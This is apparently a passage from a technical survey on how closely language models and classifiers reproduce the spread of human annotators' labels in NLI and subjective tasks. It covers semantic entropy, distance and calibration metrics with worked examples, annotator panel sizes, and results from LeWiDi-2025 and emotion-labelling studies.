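Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, gave models the same instructions that human NLI annotators had received. They created variation by changing the generation settings, using different sizes of model from one family, and pooling distinct models. The pools could produce humanlike label distributions, although the models also disagreed in idiosyncratic ways.

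A distribution pooled from several models depends on which models are included. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), labels varied much more between models from different providers than between models from the same provider. Giving a model particular experts' writing and telling it to imitate them produced little variation. So a large pool of models from one provider may contain few independent judgments.

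A weak model's mistake also counts as much as a defensible reading. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* reports that, across 825 utterances, the majority label from three 2025 models was less accurate where the models disagreed more. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that models disagree with each other much more on texts that divide people, and takes this as a sign that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or the instructions. That may be right, but difficult texts with only one meaning could produce the same pattern, because people and models both make more mistakes on them.

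### Grouping free text by meaning

All of these methods can use a fixed list of labels. A researcher could also find out which readings a model produces without such a list by asking it what "John and Anna are married" means and sampling ten free-text answers. "They are husband and wife" and "Anna is John's wife" are different strings with the same meaning here, so counting distinct strings would exaggerate the spread of readings.

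Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, solve this by grouping the answers before measuring their entropy. They sample several answers and put two in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. They then add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy of the totals, which they call semantic entropy:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x) for all answers s in group c

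SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over all groups c

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Because the first two answers mean the same thing, they are grouped together, which gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a version of semantic entropy for models whose probabilities are unavailable. It uses the share of sampled answers in each group as p(c | x). If seven of ten answers about John and Anna meant that they were married to each other and three meant only that each was married, the semantic entropy would be 0.61. An even split would give 0.69, the maximum for two groups.

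The result depends on how the answers are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues judged entailment with a classifier trained on MNLI, one of the datasets behind ChaosNLI. They checked it by hand on 300 answers and found it 92.7% accurate for one set of factual questions and 95.5% for another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic groupings with a person's, using measures where 1 is a perfect match. Three methods, including two that use entailment, scored between 0.60 and 0.89.

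Grouping is probably harder when the answers explain an ambiguous sentence. "They are husband and wife" entails "they are married", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a test that requires entailment in both directions would put an answer that only repeats the ambiguous word in a separate group. An answer with an extra detail could also end up alone. These extra groups would raise the entropy without adding a reading.

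A low semantic entropy is also hard to interpret. A model that always answered "they are married to each other" would have a value of zero, and so would one that always answered "it could mean either". Semantic entropy doesn't show which reading is more common, so researchers who want to compare the model with people need the share of answers in each group. Kuhn and colleagues point out that semantic entropy also depends on the sampling temperature.

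### Predicting people and answering as they do

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* contains the largest direct comparison of stated and sampled distributions. Ni and colleagues tested 120 controlled settings, combining four model sizes (8 to 70 billion parameters), three reasoning settings and five sets of labels, each with and without examples in the prompt. The labels were yes-or-no judgments about hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers, so none of the tasks was NLI.

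Stated proportions won in 95% of the settings on tracking human variance and in 92.5% on distance from the human distribution, but in only 28.3% on predicting the majority label. The variance score is the correlation between the human and predicted variances across items, where an item that a share p of annotators label "yes" has variance p(1 − p). The win percentages don't show how large the differences were.

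The wording of the two prompts explains at least some of this result. Ni and colleagues got the stated proportion by asking what share of annotators would choose a label, and the sampled distribution by asking ten times which label the annotators would most likely choose. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators call a post hateful. The correct answer to the second question is "hateful" every time, so a model that answered perfectly would produce a distribution of 100% to 0% and miss the human distribution by 30 percentage points. The comparison is good evidence that researchers who want an estimate of human disagreement should ask for one, but it doesn't show how a model's own judgments would be distributed.

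Earlier results on the two methods also conflict. Ni and colleagues cite Meister and colleagues among those who found stated proportions more effective, but they cite a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues as contradicting that finding.

Ni and colleagues also criticise Lee and colleagues for asking models to solve NLI items without telling them to consider possible disagreement. The criticism is fair if the aim is to predict annotators' labels, but Lee and colleagues' approach is better for finding out how a model interprets a sentence when the prompt doesn't mention ambiguity.

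A person can estimate that 55% of readers would choose neutral for the "married" pair and still choose contradiction. A model might likewise state 55% and answer contradiction in 97 of 100 runs. Its estimate would show that it has learned something about how people respond, even though it nearly always acts on one reading. Evidence that a model can estimate the spread of human answers is therefore not evidence that its own answers have that spread, or vice versa. An application that asks only for a label would get contradiction almost every time, however good the estimate.

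Meister and colleagues suggest passing the stated proportions to a separate random sampler when simulating people. That could produce a realistic set of survey answers, but their variation would come from the sampler, not from how the model answers. A humanlike spread in the sampled answers does not prove knowledge about people either, because a well-chosen temperature can produce such a spread.

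## How the two distributions are compared, and what accuracy hides

Most evaluations of language models report accuracy, which is the share of items on which the model's most probable label matches the one most annotators chose. Accuracy doesn't measure how close the model's probabilities are to the human shares. Suppose 50% of annotators label an NLI item entailment, 40% neutral and 10% contradiction. A confident model that gives these labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 counts as correct because its top label is entailment. A close model that gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 counts as wrong because its top label is neutral, although its probabilities are nearly the same as the human shares. A uniform model gives each label one third on every item, so it has no top label.

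Luck also partly determines which of the first two models counts as correct. If five people from this population labelled the item, neutral would get more votes than entailment 34% of the time, and the confident model would then be counted as wrong and the close model as right. With 100 people, this would still happen about 13% of the time.

### Distances between two distributions

Let h(k) be the share of annotators who chose label k, and f(k) the model's probability for that label. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences, and total variation is half of that sum:

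Manhattan(h, f) = Σ |h(k) − f(k)|

TV(h, f) = ½ Σ |h(k) − f(k)|

Total variation, the distance Meister and colleagues used for survey answers, runs from 0 to 1. For the confident model, the differences are 0.48, 0.39 and 0.09, so the Manhattan distance is their sum, 0.96, and the total variation is half that, 0.48.

Other measures use logarithms. Cross-entropy is the average of −log f(k) over the annotators' labels, so it is high when the model gave little probability to labels that people chose:

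CE(h, f) = −Σ h(k) log f(k)

A perfect model does not score zero on cross-entropy unless the annotators are unanimous. Its score equals the entropy of the human distribution, H(h) = −Σ h(k) log h(k). The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts that amount, so that a perfect model scores zero on every item:

KL(h‖f) = Σ h(k) log [h(k) / f(k)] = CE(h, f) − H(h)

KL divergence changes if h and f trade places. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric, because it compares both distributions with their average, m = ½(h + f):

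JSD(h, f) = ½ KL(h‖m) + ½ KL(f‖m)

The table applies these measures to the invented item. It uses base-2 logarithms, which keep JSD between 0 and 1 and give a human entropy of 1.36. Using natural logarithms, as in the earlier semantic entropy example, would multiply the entropy, cross-entropy, KL and JSD values by 0.69.

| | Confident model | Close model | Uniform model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
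| Top label matches the majority | yes | no | no top label |
| Manhattan distance | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Total variation | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Cross-entropy | 3.34 | 1.39 | 1.58 |
| KL divergence | 1.98 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| JSD | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

All five measures rank the close model first and the confident model last, whereas accuracy ranks the confident model above the close one. The measures can disagree on other items, mainly because they treat very small probabilities differently. If the confident model lowered its two small probabilities from 0.01 to 0.001, its total variation would rise only from 0.48 to 0.50, but its KL divergence would rise from 1.98 to 3.62. If it gave the neutral label a probability of zero, its KL divergence would be infinite. Zeros often occur when researchers estimate the model's distribution from ten sampled answers, since a label with a probability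 of 0.1 is missing from about a third of such batches.

JSD stays finite because the average m is above zero wherever either distribution is. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) prefers the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of JSD, to KL divergence because it is more stable. Papers don't always make clear whether they report the divergence or the distance, and the difference is large. The confident model has a divergence of 0.26 but a distance of 0.51. The scores from Lee and colleagues in the previous section are distances.

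Cross-entropy can also score a bad prediction on one item better than a perfect prediction on another. On the invented item, a perfect model scores 1.36. On an item where all annotators agree, a model that gives their label a probability of only 0.5 scores 1.00, and lower is better. Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024), in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, found that cross-entropy can give paradoxical results and that Manhattan and Euclidean distances behave more intuitively, at least when there are two labels. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, cite that work as a reason for dropping cross-entropy from the Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition in predicting annotators' labels.

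### Overconfidence and hedging

Any of these distances shows that the confident model is overconfident. But the uniform model scores better, with a total variation of 0.23 against 0.48, even though its output doesn't depend on the sentence. The uniform model has an advantage whenever people disagree, but does much worse when they agree. If every annotator chose entailment, its total variation would be 0.67, compared with 0.02 for the confident model.

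The mixture of items therefore determines which model has the lower average. In a dataset with only these two kinds of item, the uniform model would have the lower average if fewer than about 28% of the items were unanimous. ChaosNLI consists mostly of disputed items, so a model that hedges on every item will look better there than on ordinary NLI data.

To find out whether a model can tell disputed items from clear ones, researchers use the variance correlation mentioned in the previous section. If uᵢ is the human variance on item i and vᵢ the model's, it is Pearson's r between them:

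r = Σ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √[Σ (uᵢ − ū)² · Σ (vᵢ − v̄)²]

Here ū and v̄ are the averages over all items. With three or more labels, researchers often use the entropy of each distribution instead of the variance, a measure that Plank traces to Uma and colleagues (2020). The correlation is undefined for the uniform model and for a model that is 98% confident on every item, because each model's entropy is the same on every item.

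The correlation can't replace the distance, though. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* shows why with two small examples. If the human shares on two items are 0.4 and 0.5 and the model predicts 0.1 and 0.2, the variances rise together and the correlation is perfect, but each prediction is off by 0.3. A model can also predict 0.8 where the human share is 0.2, which gives the right variance but the wrong label.

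In the opposite example, the human shares are 0.33 and 0.40. One model predicts 0.40 and 0.33, for an average error of 0.07, and another predicts 0.15 and 0.40, for an average error of 0.09. The first model is closer, but only the second assigns more variance to the item that divided people more. Two items always give a correlation of 1 or −1, so these examples show only how the two measures can rank models differently. Ni and colleagues don't compute the correlation on the subset they selected for high disagreement, where the human variance can't differ much between items.

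*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) shows the same separation in trained models. Kohli fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, an 86-million-parameter classifier that had already learned NLI, on 2,179 items from ChaosNLI and tested it on 467 others. One version learned from the majority label alone and another from the full distribution of 100 votes. Others learned from smoothed labels, which give the majority label a probability of 1 − α and spread the remaining α evenly over all the labels, including the majority label. With three labels and α = 0.3, the training target for every item is 0.8 for the majority label and 0.1 for each of the others, so smoothing trains the model to be equally uncertain whether or not people disagreed about the item.

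| Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence | Entropy correlation | Calibration error against the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.769 | 0.226 | 0.487 | 0.036 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.774 | 0.177 | 0.460 | 0.099 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.201 | 0.446 | 0.201 |
| Full human distribution | 0.778 | 0.136 | 0.643 | 0.098 |

The four versions are equally good by accuracy but differ in KL divergence. Smoothing at α = 0.3 brings more than half of the improvement in KL divergence that the human distributions bring, yet the entropy correlation shows that the model learned nothing from smoothing about which items are disputed.

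Kohli also divided the test items into thirds by human entropy. On the most disputed third, heavy smoothing (α = 0.5) had the lowest KL divergence, 0.143 compared with 0.167 for training on the full distribution. On the clearest third, it did worse than training on the full distribution, 0.265 compared with 0.121. A benchmark made up only of highly disputed items would have ranked heavy smoothing first, even though it spreads probability across the labels on clear items too.

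### How many annotators a comparison needs

The human distribution is an estimate from a limited number of votes. Suppose people truly split 50/50 between two labels and a perfect model predicts exactly that. Five annotators can't split evenly. They divide 3 to 2 with probability 20/32, 4 to 1 with probability 10/32, and 5 to 0 with probability 2/32, which gives total variations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The perfect model's average total variation is therefore 0.19.

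| Annotators per item | Average total variation of a perfect model, 50/50 split |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of annotators, so halving it takes about four times as many. It also depends on the item, since the panel's size makes no difference if everyone agrees. On evenly split items, a model's score of 0.20 would be close to the best possible against five annotators, but poor against 100.

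Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, used small panels to estimate how good a model could realistically be. For each SNLI item in ChaosNLI, they drew 20 of the 100 votes and treated the result as a model's prediction. They drew a second panel the same way and compared both with RoBERTa, a 2019 classifier they had fine-tuned on SNLI. The two panels had almost identical distributions of errors, with a KL divergence of 0.004 between them. The divergence between a panel and RoBERTa was 0.688, and RoBERTa made many large errors that the panels didn't. The paper's description suggests that each panel's 20 votes were among the 100 used to score it, which would give the panels a slight advantage, but that can't explain a difference of this size.

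Very small panels add error and can also reverse a ranking. Suppose each item has only one human label, and models are scored by their total variation distance from it. For an item with human shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected score is 1 − Σ h(k) f(k), which is 0.58 for a perfect model and 0.505 for the overconfident one. The overconfident model therefore gets the better (lower) score. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences, avoids this problem. Its expected value against a single label is 0.58 for the perfect model and 0.97 for the overconfident one.

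Statisticians call a score proper if, on average over the labels that people might give, no prediction does better than the true distribution. The Brier score and cross-entropy are proper. Baan, Aziz and colleagues list this property among the advantages of total variation too, but the single-label example shows that total variation has this property only when the human distribution is already known. A proper score is safer when each item has few annotators.

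Having few annotators also lowers correlations. Kohli found that the entropy of three votes correlates at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for 20. A model that predicted the entropy of the 100 votes exactly would therefore reach only about 0.44 against panels of three. A low correlation on a dataset with three annotators may be due more to the small number of votes than to the model.

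Kohli's main experiment varied the number of votes used for training but used all 100 in every test. Each percentage is a share of the improvement gained by training on 100 votes instead of the majority label.

| Votes per training item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

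Ten votes are nearly enough for KL divergence, while the entropy correlation needs between 20 and 50. Kohli explains that KL divergence depends mostly on the probability of the majority label, which a few votes estimate well, while entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the rarer labels. Noise in small samples accounts for part of the gap at three votes, but the order of the two measures stayed the same after a correction for it. The gap at three votes was 32 points with a larger RoBERTa model and 28 points on DICES-990, a set of safety ratings with two labels.

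These thresholds apply to training small classifiers. Kohli's test and validation items kept all their votes, so the thresholds don't show that ten annotators are enough to test a model. Any smaller test panel would be subject to the error in the first table of this subsection. Kohli leaves large language models to later work.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulates how often researchers could detect a real difference between two models. More items help with every measure, and more ratings per item make each item's score more precise, but the best balance depends on the measure. The paper suggests that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worth their cost. The simulation probably understates how many ratings are needed, because it leaves out the habits that real annotators carry from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility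 in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that including these habits raises the best number of raters for mean absolute error from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

### Calibration without a single correct answer

Calibration, which holds a model's probabilities to the confidence standard described earlier, looks like a natural remedy for overconfidence. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the N predictions into bins by the probability of the top label, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average probability:

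ECE = Σ (|B| / N) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|, summed over all bins B

Expected calibration error (ECE) works if each item has one correct label. When people disagree, researchers usually treat the majority label as correct, and Baan, Aziz and colleagues show that a perfect prediction of the human distribution then counts as badly calibrated. Suppose a dataset contains 100 items that all divide people 50, 40 and 10, and a model predicts exactly those shares. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is 0.5. Its ECE is the gap between the two, 0.5. To bring that to zero, the model would have to assign a probability of 1 to labels that only half the annotators chose.

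They demonstrated this on the 1,514 SNLI items in ChaosNLI with an "oracle" that outputs the actual shares of the 100 votes.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature adjusted | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average total variation | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The oracle is a perfect model, but its ECE of 0.25 is the worst of the three. Because its accuracy is 1, that ECE only reflects the majority label's average vote share of 75%.

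The middle column shows that an improvement in ECE can be misleading. Dividing RoBERTa's scores by a temperature of 2 removed most of its calibration error but only slightly reduced the distance between its predictions and the annotators' distribution. The adjustment left fewer items with very large errors, but also fewer that were almost exactly right. RoBERTa's predictions had been too certain on average, and afterward they were more uncertain than people were. The researchers chose the temperature using the test data, so this was a best case for the method.

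Matching people well can thus worsen a model's calibration score. In Kohli's results, training on the full human distribution raised ECE from 0.036 to 0.098 while lowering KL divergence by 40%. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) offers the same explanation for its own method's ECE of 0.193, well above the best baseline's 0.061. But heavy smoothing also had a high ECE in Kohli's experiment, because of hedging. A high ECE alone therefore can't show whether a model is matching people or hedging, and telling the two apart requires measuring how far its distribution is from the annotators'.

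Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, agree that the majority label is the wrong target but keep ECE. They draw a label at random from the annotators' distribution for each item, compute ECE against those labels, and average over 100 draws. On the 50/40/10 items, the perfect model gives its top label a probability of 0.5, and a randomly drawn annotator chooses that label half the time, so its ECE is now zero apart from sampling noise. They defend this as a measure of the overconfidence a user would experience if each prediction were compared with one random person's judgment.

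They also show how fitting a temperature to majority labels can go wrong. In an artificial dataset, one group of points has a true split of 70/30, but each point carries the majority label. Fitting the temperature to those labels gave 0.62, which makes the model more confident. ECE against the majority fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while ECE against randomly drawn labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

The damage was smaller on real NLI data. RoBERTa-Large began with an ECE of 27.8% against randomly drawn ChaosNLI labels. Fitting a temperature to majority labels reduced it to 10.6%, fitting to the full human distributions reduced it to 3.2%, and fitting to a single random vote per item reduced it to 2.8%. This is compatible with Kohli's larger numbers, because Tao and colleagues were estimating one temperature from about 1,500 items, while Kohli's model had to learn what makes particular items divisive.

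Their version of ECE uses a better target, but it still averages over many items. Suppose people split 90/10 on one item and 50/50 on another, and a model gives the same top label a probability of 0.7 on both. A random annotator agrees with that label 70% of the time overall, so the model is perfectly calibrated by this measure. Yet it is off by 0.2 on each item and doesn't distinguish the disputed item from the other. Tao and colleagues also report the Brier score and cross-entropy, which are computed item by item and do penalize these errors. Those scores are the relevant ones for judging whether a model reproduces the spread of human answers.

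### Model confidence and human variation

The dispute over calibration comes partly from treating the same probabilities as both the model's confidence and a forecast of human labels. Baan and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary training gives a classifier no way to represent uncertainty about whether its prediction is correct, because training produces only one set of parameters and so one distribution per text. That distribution can describe variation among labels, but most training data has one label per item, so any match with human variation may be a by-product of how the model generalises.

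An example with four models illustrates their proposal to represent the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Suppose each model gives neutral and contradiction a probability of 0.5, so they all predict that people will split. Now suppose two models give neutral a probability of 1 and the other two give contradiction a probability of 1. The average prediction is the same, but no model predicts a split. The entropy of the average is 1 bit in both cases, while the average entropy of the individual models is 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second. The difference between these two quantities measures how much the models disagree. This measure depends on which models are included, and if they all make the same error, it will be low even though they are wrong.

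Baan and colleagues also suggest training a separate module to predict when the main model will be wrong. Such estimates are difficult to check because annotators' votes don't show how uncertain a model should be about itself. The usual substitute is to let the system decline the items it is least sure about and see whether it does better on the rest. This test also needs a rule for what counts as correct, so on disputed items evaluators must again choose between the majority label and the full distribution.

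Calibrating to a single label can be reasonable in some tasks. If annotation guidelines prescribe one interpretation, any remaining disagreement is error by definition, and Baan and colleagues accept that it is then safe to train a model's probabilities to express confidence. They also concede that a test can be useful even if nobody designed the model to pass it. A developer can reasonably use ECE to learn when a classifier will contradict the official label, as long as they don't take the result as evidence that the model has captured how people differ.

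## How closely models reproduce human label distributions

ChaosNLI's 2020 scores are the starting point for most later comparisons. The strongest classifier then was RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-parameter model fine-tuned on ordinary NLI labels. It picked the majority label on 78.7% of the SNLI items but only 63.5% of the MNLI items. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* compared the model's probabilities with the 100 human votes on each item. The average Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.220 on SNLI and 0.306 on MNLI. By comparison, a model that gives each of the three labels equal probability scores 0.25 on an item where people split 50, 40 and 10.

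Researchers soon came closer to human label distributions by building classifiers to predict them. The table gives the average distances that *SHALA-LLM* collects from this early work, including methods by Meissner and colleagues (2021) and Zhou and colleagues (2022). The last row gives the best-known result from Lee and colleagues, who prompted a language model and counted its answers.

| Work | Model or method | SNLI items | MNLI items |
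|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, 2020 | RoBERTa-Large, ordinary NLI labels | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| Meissner and colleagues, 2021 | Classifier with a changed training target | 0.189 | 0.223 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2022 | Classifier built to predict opinion distributions | 0.181 | 0.197 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Flan-T5, sampled answers | 0.231 | 0.260 |

Small differences between the rows mean little. For the same pair of distributions, natural logarithms give a distance about 17% smaller than base-2 logarithms do, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same base.

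Lee and colleagues tested nine language models on ChaosNLI, including three from the Flan-T5 family. The nine models had between 780 million and 175 billion parameters. None matched the human label distributions more closely than RoBERTa-Large on the SNLI items or on αNLI, where people choose between two explanations, though a few did on the MNLI items. The largest model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, was further from the human distributions than RoBERTa-Large on all three parts of the dataset.

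That is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the models also differed in how much NLI data they had been trained on. Flan-T5, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML-Max were trained on NLI tasks during instruction tuning, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how much NLI data was used to train text-davinci-003. Within the Flan-T5 family, where the training was similar, larger models did match people better on ChaosNLI.

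Lee and colleagues also examined the 100 items whose human labels had the highest entropy. Every model was less accurate on these items, and the best reached 52%. Stable Vicuna came closest to the human distribution on them, although its accuracy on the SNLI items was 34.2%, about what guessing would give (33.3%). Lee and colleagues call this match a coincidence, which seems right, since a model that spreads its probability across the labels will be close to the human distribution wherever people are split.

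All of these language models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison with a small fine-tuned classifier is less outdated.

### The 2025 shared task

The Learning with Disagreements shared task lets many teams work on the same data. The first edition, in 2021, combined six collections of text and images, and few teams took part. Thirty teams submitted predictions to the 2023 edition, which used only text and concentrated on subjective judgments such as misogyny and hate speech. Its organisers scored systems partly by cross-entropy and partly by F1, which measures how well the predicted labels match a single correct label.

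Leonardelli and colleagues dropped F1 from the 2025 edition, so no score rewarded a system for matching the majority label. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label that each named annotator would give, or both. Fifteen teams submitted predictions, on up to four datasets:

- The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus has 7,036 English replies, which four to six people each rated from 1 to 6 for sarcasm.
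- MultiPICo has 18,778 replies from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages. About five people per reply judged whether it was ironic.
- The paraphrase dataset has 500 pairs of questions from Quora. The same four people rated every pair from −5 to 5.
- The NLI dataset is VariErr, with the labels its four annotators gave before they reviewed any reasons.

The organisers used Manhattan distance for irony and a version of it for VariErr, where annotators could choose several labels. For the two rating scales they used Wasserstein distance, which weights probability by how far it has to move to match the human ratings. If everyone rates a reply 1, a system that predicts 2 with certainty gets a distance of 1, and one that predicts 6 with certainty gets a distance of 5. Manhattan distance would be the same for both predictions.

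There were two baselines. One made random predictions, and the other predicted the most frequent distribution in the training data for every item.

| Dataset | Random | Most frequent distribution | Lowest distance | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.543 | 1.170 | 0.746 | Opt-ICL |
| Irony | 0.687 | 0.518 | 0.422 | Opt-ICL |
| Paraphrases | 3.350 | 3.231 | 0.983 | twinhter |
| VariErr NLI | 0.676 | 0.595 | 0.233 | twinhter |

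Compared with the second baseline, the best systems reduced the distance by 70% on paraphrases, 61% on VariErr, 36% on sarcasm and 19% on irony. Two teams did worse than this baseline, a constant prediction, on both sarcasm and irony.

Part of the remaining distance on irony must be sampling noise. With two labels, a Manhattan distance of 0.422 means that the predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 0.21 on average. With only five annotators, even a perfect forecast is off by an average of 0.19 on evenly split items, as calculated earlier, and by 0.13 on items split 80 to 20. This unavoidable error is smaller still on items where nearly everyone agrees, so the best system had room to improve, though by less than the full 0.422.

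Opt-ICL, by Sorensen and Choi, had the best average rank in the competition. They first trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets with a lot of human disagreement, then fine-tuned it on each competition dataset. To predict a label, they filled the prompt with as many of one annotator's earlier labels as would fit, and asked how that annotator would label the new item. They repeated this for each annotator to get the distribution. When they tested the system with parts removed, including the annotators' earlier labels improved performance a lot, while including demographic details barely helped.

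DeMeVa, which came second, also predicted each annotator separately, using ten of that person's labels. Twinhter, which came third, predicted annotators separately too, but with a much smaller BERT-based classifier that treated each combination of text and annotator as a separate training example. The top three systems therefore all built their label distributions from predictions for individual annotators, which requires data on those annotators. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure how well the systems would predict annotators they had not seen.

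The results on paraphrases and VariErr call for further caution because all three leading systems used the explanations that annotators had written for their labels. An explanation often reveals the label it supports, so predicting disagreement is easier for a system that reads the explanations for an item than for one that reads only the text. The entry by Staliūnaitė and Vlachos is more informative on this point. It tied for first place on VariErr with a distance of 0.308, 48% below the constant baseline's. They had a language model generate 128 explanations per item, grouped them by meaning and computed their semantic entropy. A predictor then combined that entropy with a representation of the text.

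Predicting each person's label was harder than predicting the distribution of labels. On irony, Opt-ICL mispredicted 28.9% of individual judgments, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most frequent label. No other team's system was significantly better than that baseline. A system can thus estimate how many people will find a reply ironic but still be poor at predicting which people will.

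### Treating models as annotators

The shared task's leading teams could learn from human labels, whereas Kulmizev and colleagues gave models only the annotators' instructions and treated each answer as coming from a separate participant in an NLI study. Pools of different models could match human label distributions, but the models' judgments and disagreements followed different patterns from those of humans.

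Both findings can be true because distributions that look similar in a coarse comparison can differ in a more detailed one. In this invented example, 100 readers and a pool of models label two items.

| | 100 readers | Pool of models | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 90% neutral, 10% contradiction | 50% neutral, 50% contradiction | 0.40 |
| Item 2 | 50% neutral, 50% contradiction | 90% neutral, 10% contradiction | 0.40 |
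| Both items together | 70% neutral, 30% contradiction | 70% neutral, 30% contradiction | 0.00 |

The pool uses each label as often as people do, and its average entropy is the same as theirs. But its labels are split on the sentence that people find clear and nearly unanimous on the one they disagree about, so someone using the pool to find contested sentences would pick the wrong one.

Models can match the human label distribution on every item and still differ from people in how their answers relate across items. Suppose ten people split evenly on each of two items, and the same five choose neutral both times because they read "some" in the same way. Ten models might also split evenly on both items, but with a different group of five choosing neutral each time. The label distributions would be identical, although the people's answers reflect a consistent difference in interpretation and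 the models' answers may not.

Kulmizev and colleagues also compared the explanations and found that the models' were longer than people's and varied much less in style. They conclude that models may be useful for generating diverse annotations but can't simply replace human annotators in studies that depend on how people actually differ. The explanations are only indirect evidence for this, since people can describe different readings in the same style.

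### Emotions and newer models

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* tests four models on 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, a dataset in which three to five people labeled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". The researchers gave the models no examples and counted the labels in 40 sampled answers per comment. Their baseline was a RoBERTa model already fine-tuned on GoEmotions.

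| Model | JSD from human distribution | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |

The four language models were only slightly more uncertain about the comments that divided people. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 did not fix this for GPT-5.4-mini. Its divergence fell from 0.575 to 0.554, but its entropy correlation stayed at about 0.21. The open models improved more, and Qwen3-8B's correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.21.

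With so few annotators per comment, the human entropies are noisy, so no model could reach a correlation near 1. RoBERTa's score shows that 0.47 was attainable. However, the researchers drew their comments from all of GoEmotions, and if RoBERTa was trained on some of them, its advantage comes partly from memory.

The paper's title overstates how well the models label the comments. When all the annotators chose the same emotion, there was no human uncertainty to miss, yet the models' average divergence on those comments ranged from 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. A model that gave the unanimous emotion a probability of only one half would score 0.31 on such a comment. Three of the four models chose disapproval too often, by 16 to 27 percentage points, and neutral too rarely.

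How well a model did depended on the emotion. Across comments, the correlation between the share of its answers naming an emotion and the share of people naming it was 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, but 0.05 to 0.18 for realization. People usually express gratitude with words like "thanks", while a reader has to infer from context that a writer has just realised something. The researchers scored each emotion by how closely its name and associated words matched the comments that expressed it, and this score had a correlation of 0.51 with the models' success. If that generalises, models should do worst on meanings that depend on context, as much of the ambiguity in AmbiEnt does.

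The paper concludes that closing the gap takes fine-tuning on the same kind of data, not a larger model. The results are consistent with the need for fine-tuning, but they don't rule out that a larger model could also close the gap, because all four language models were small.

Wang and Li (*Beyond Hard Labels*, 2026) tested two more recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, along with the open Qwen3-32B from 2025. They turned off extended reasoning and asked each model to state a probability for every category. One of the two datasets has 3,575 news sentences, each classified by five people as factual, opinion or mixed. The other has 2,235 online comments, each with at least two judgments about hate speech. The table compares the models' stated probabilities with a baseline that gives all the probability to each model's top category.

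| Model | News, stated probabilities | News, top category only | Hate speech, stated probabilities | Hate speech, top category only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.303 | 0.280 | 0.332 |

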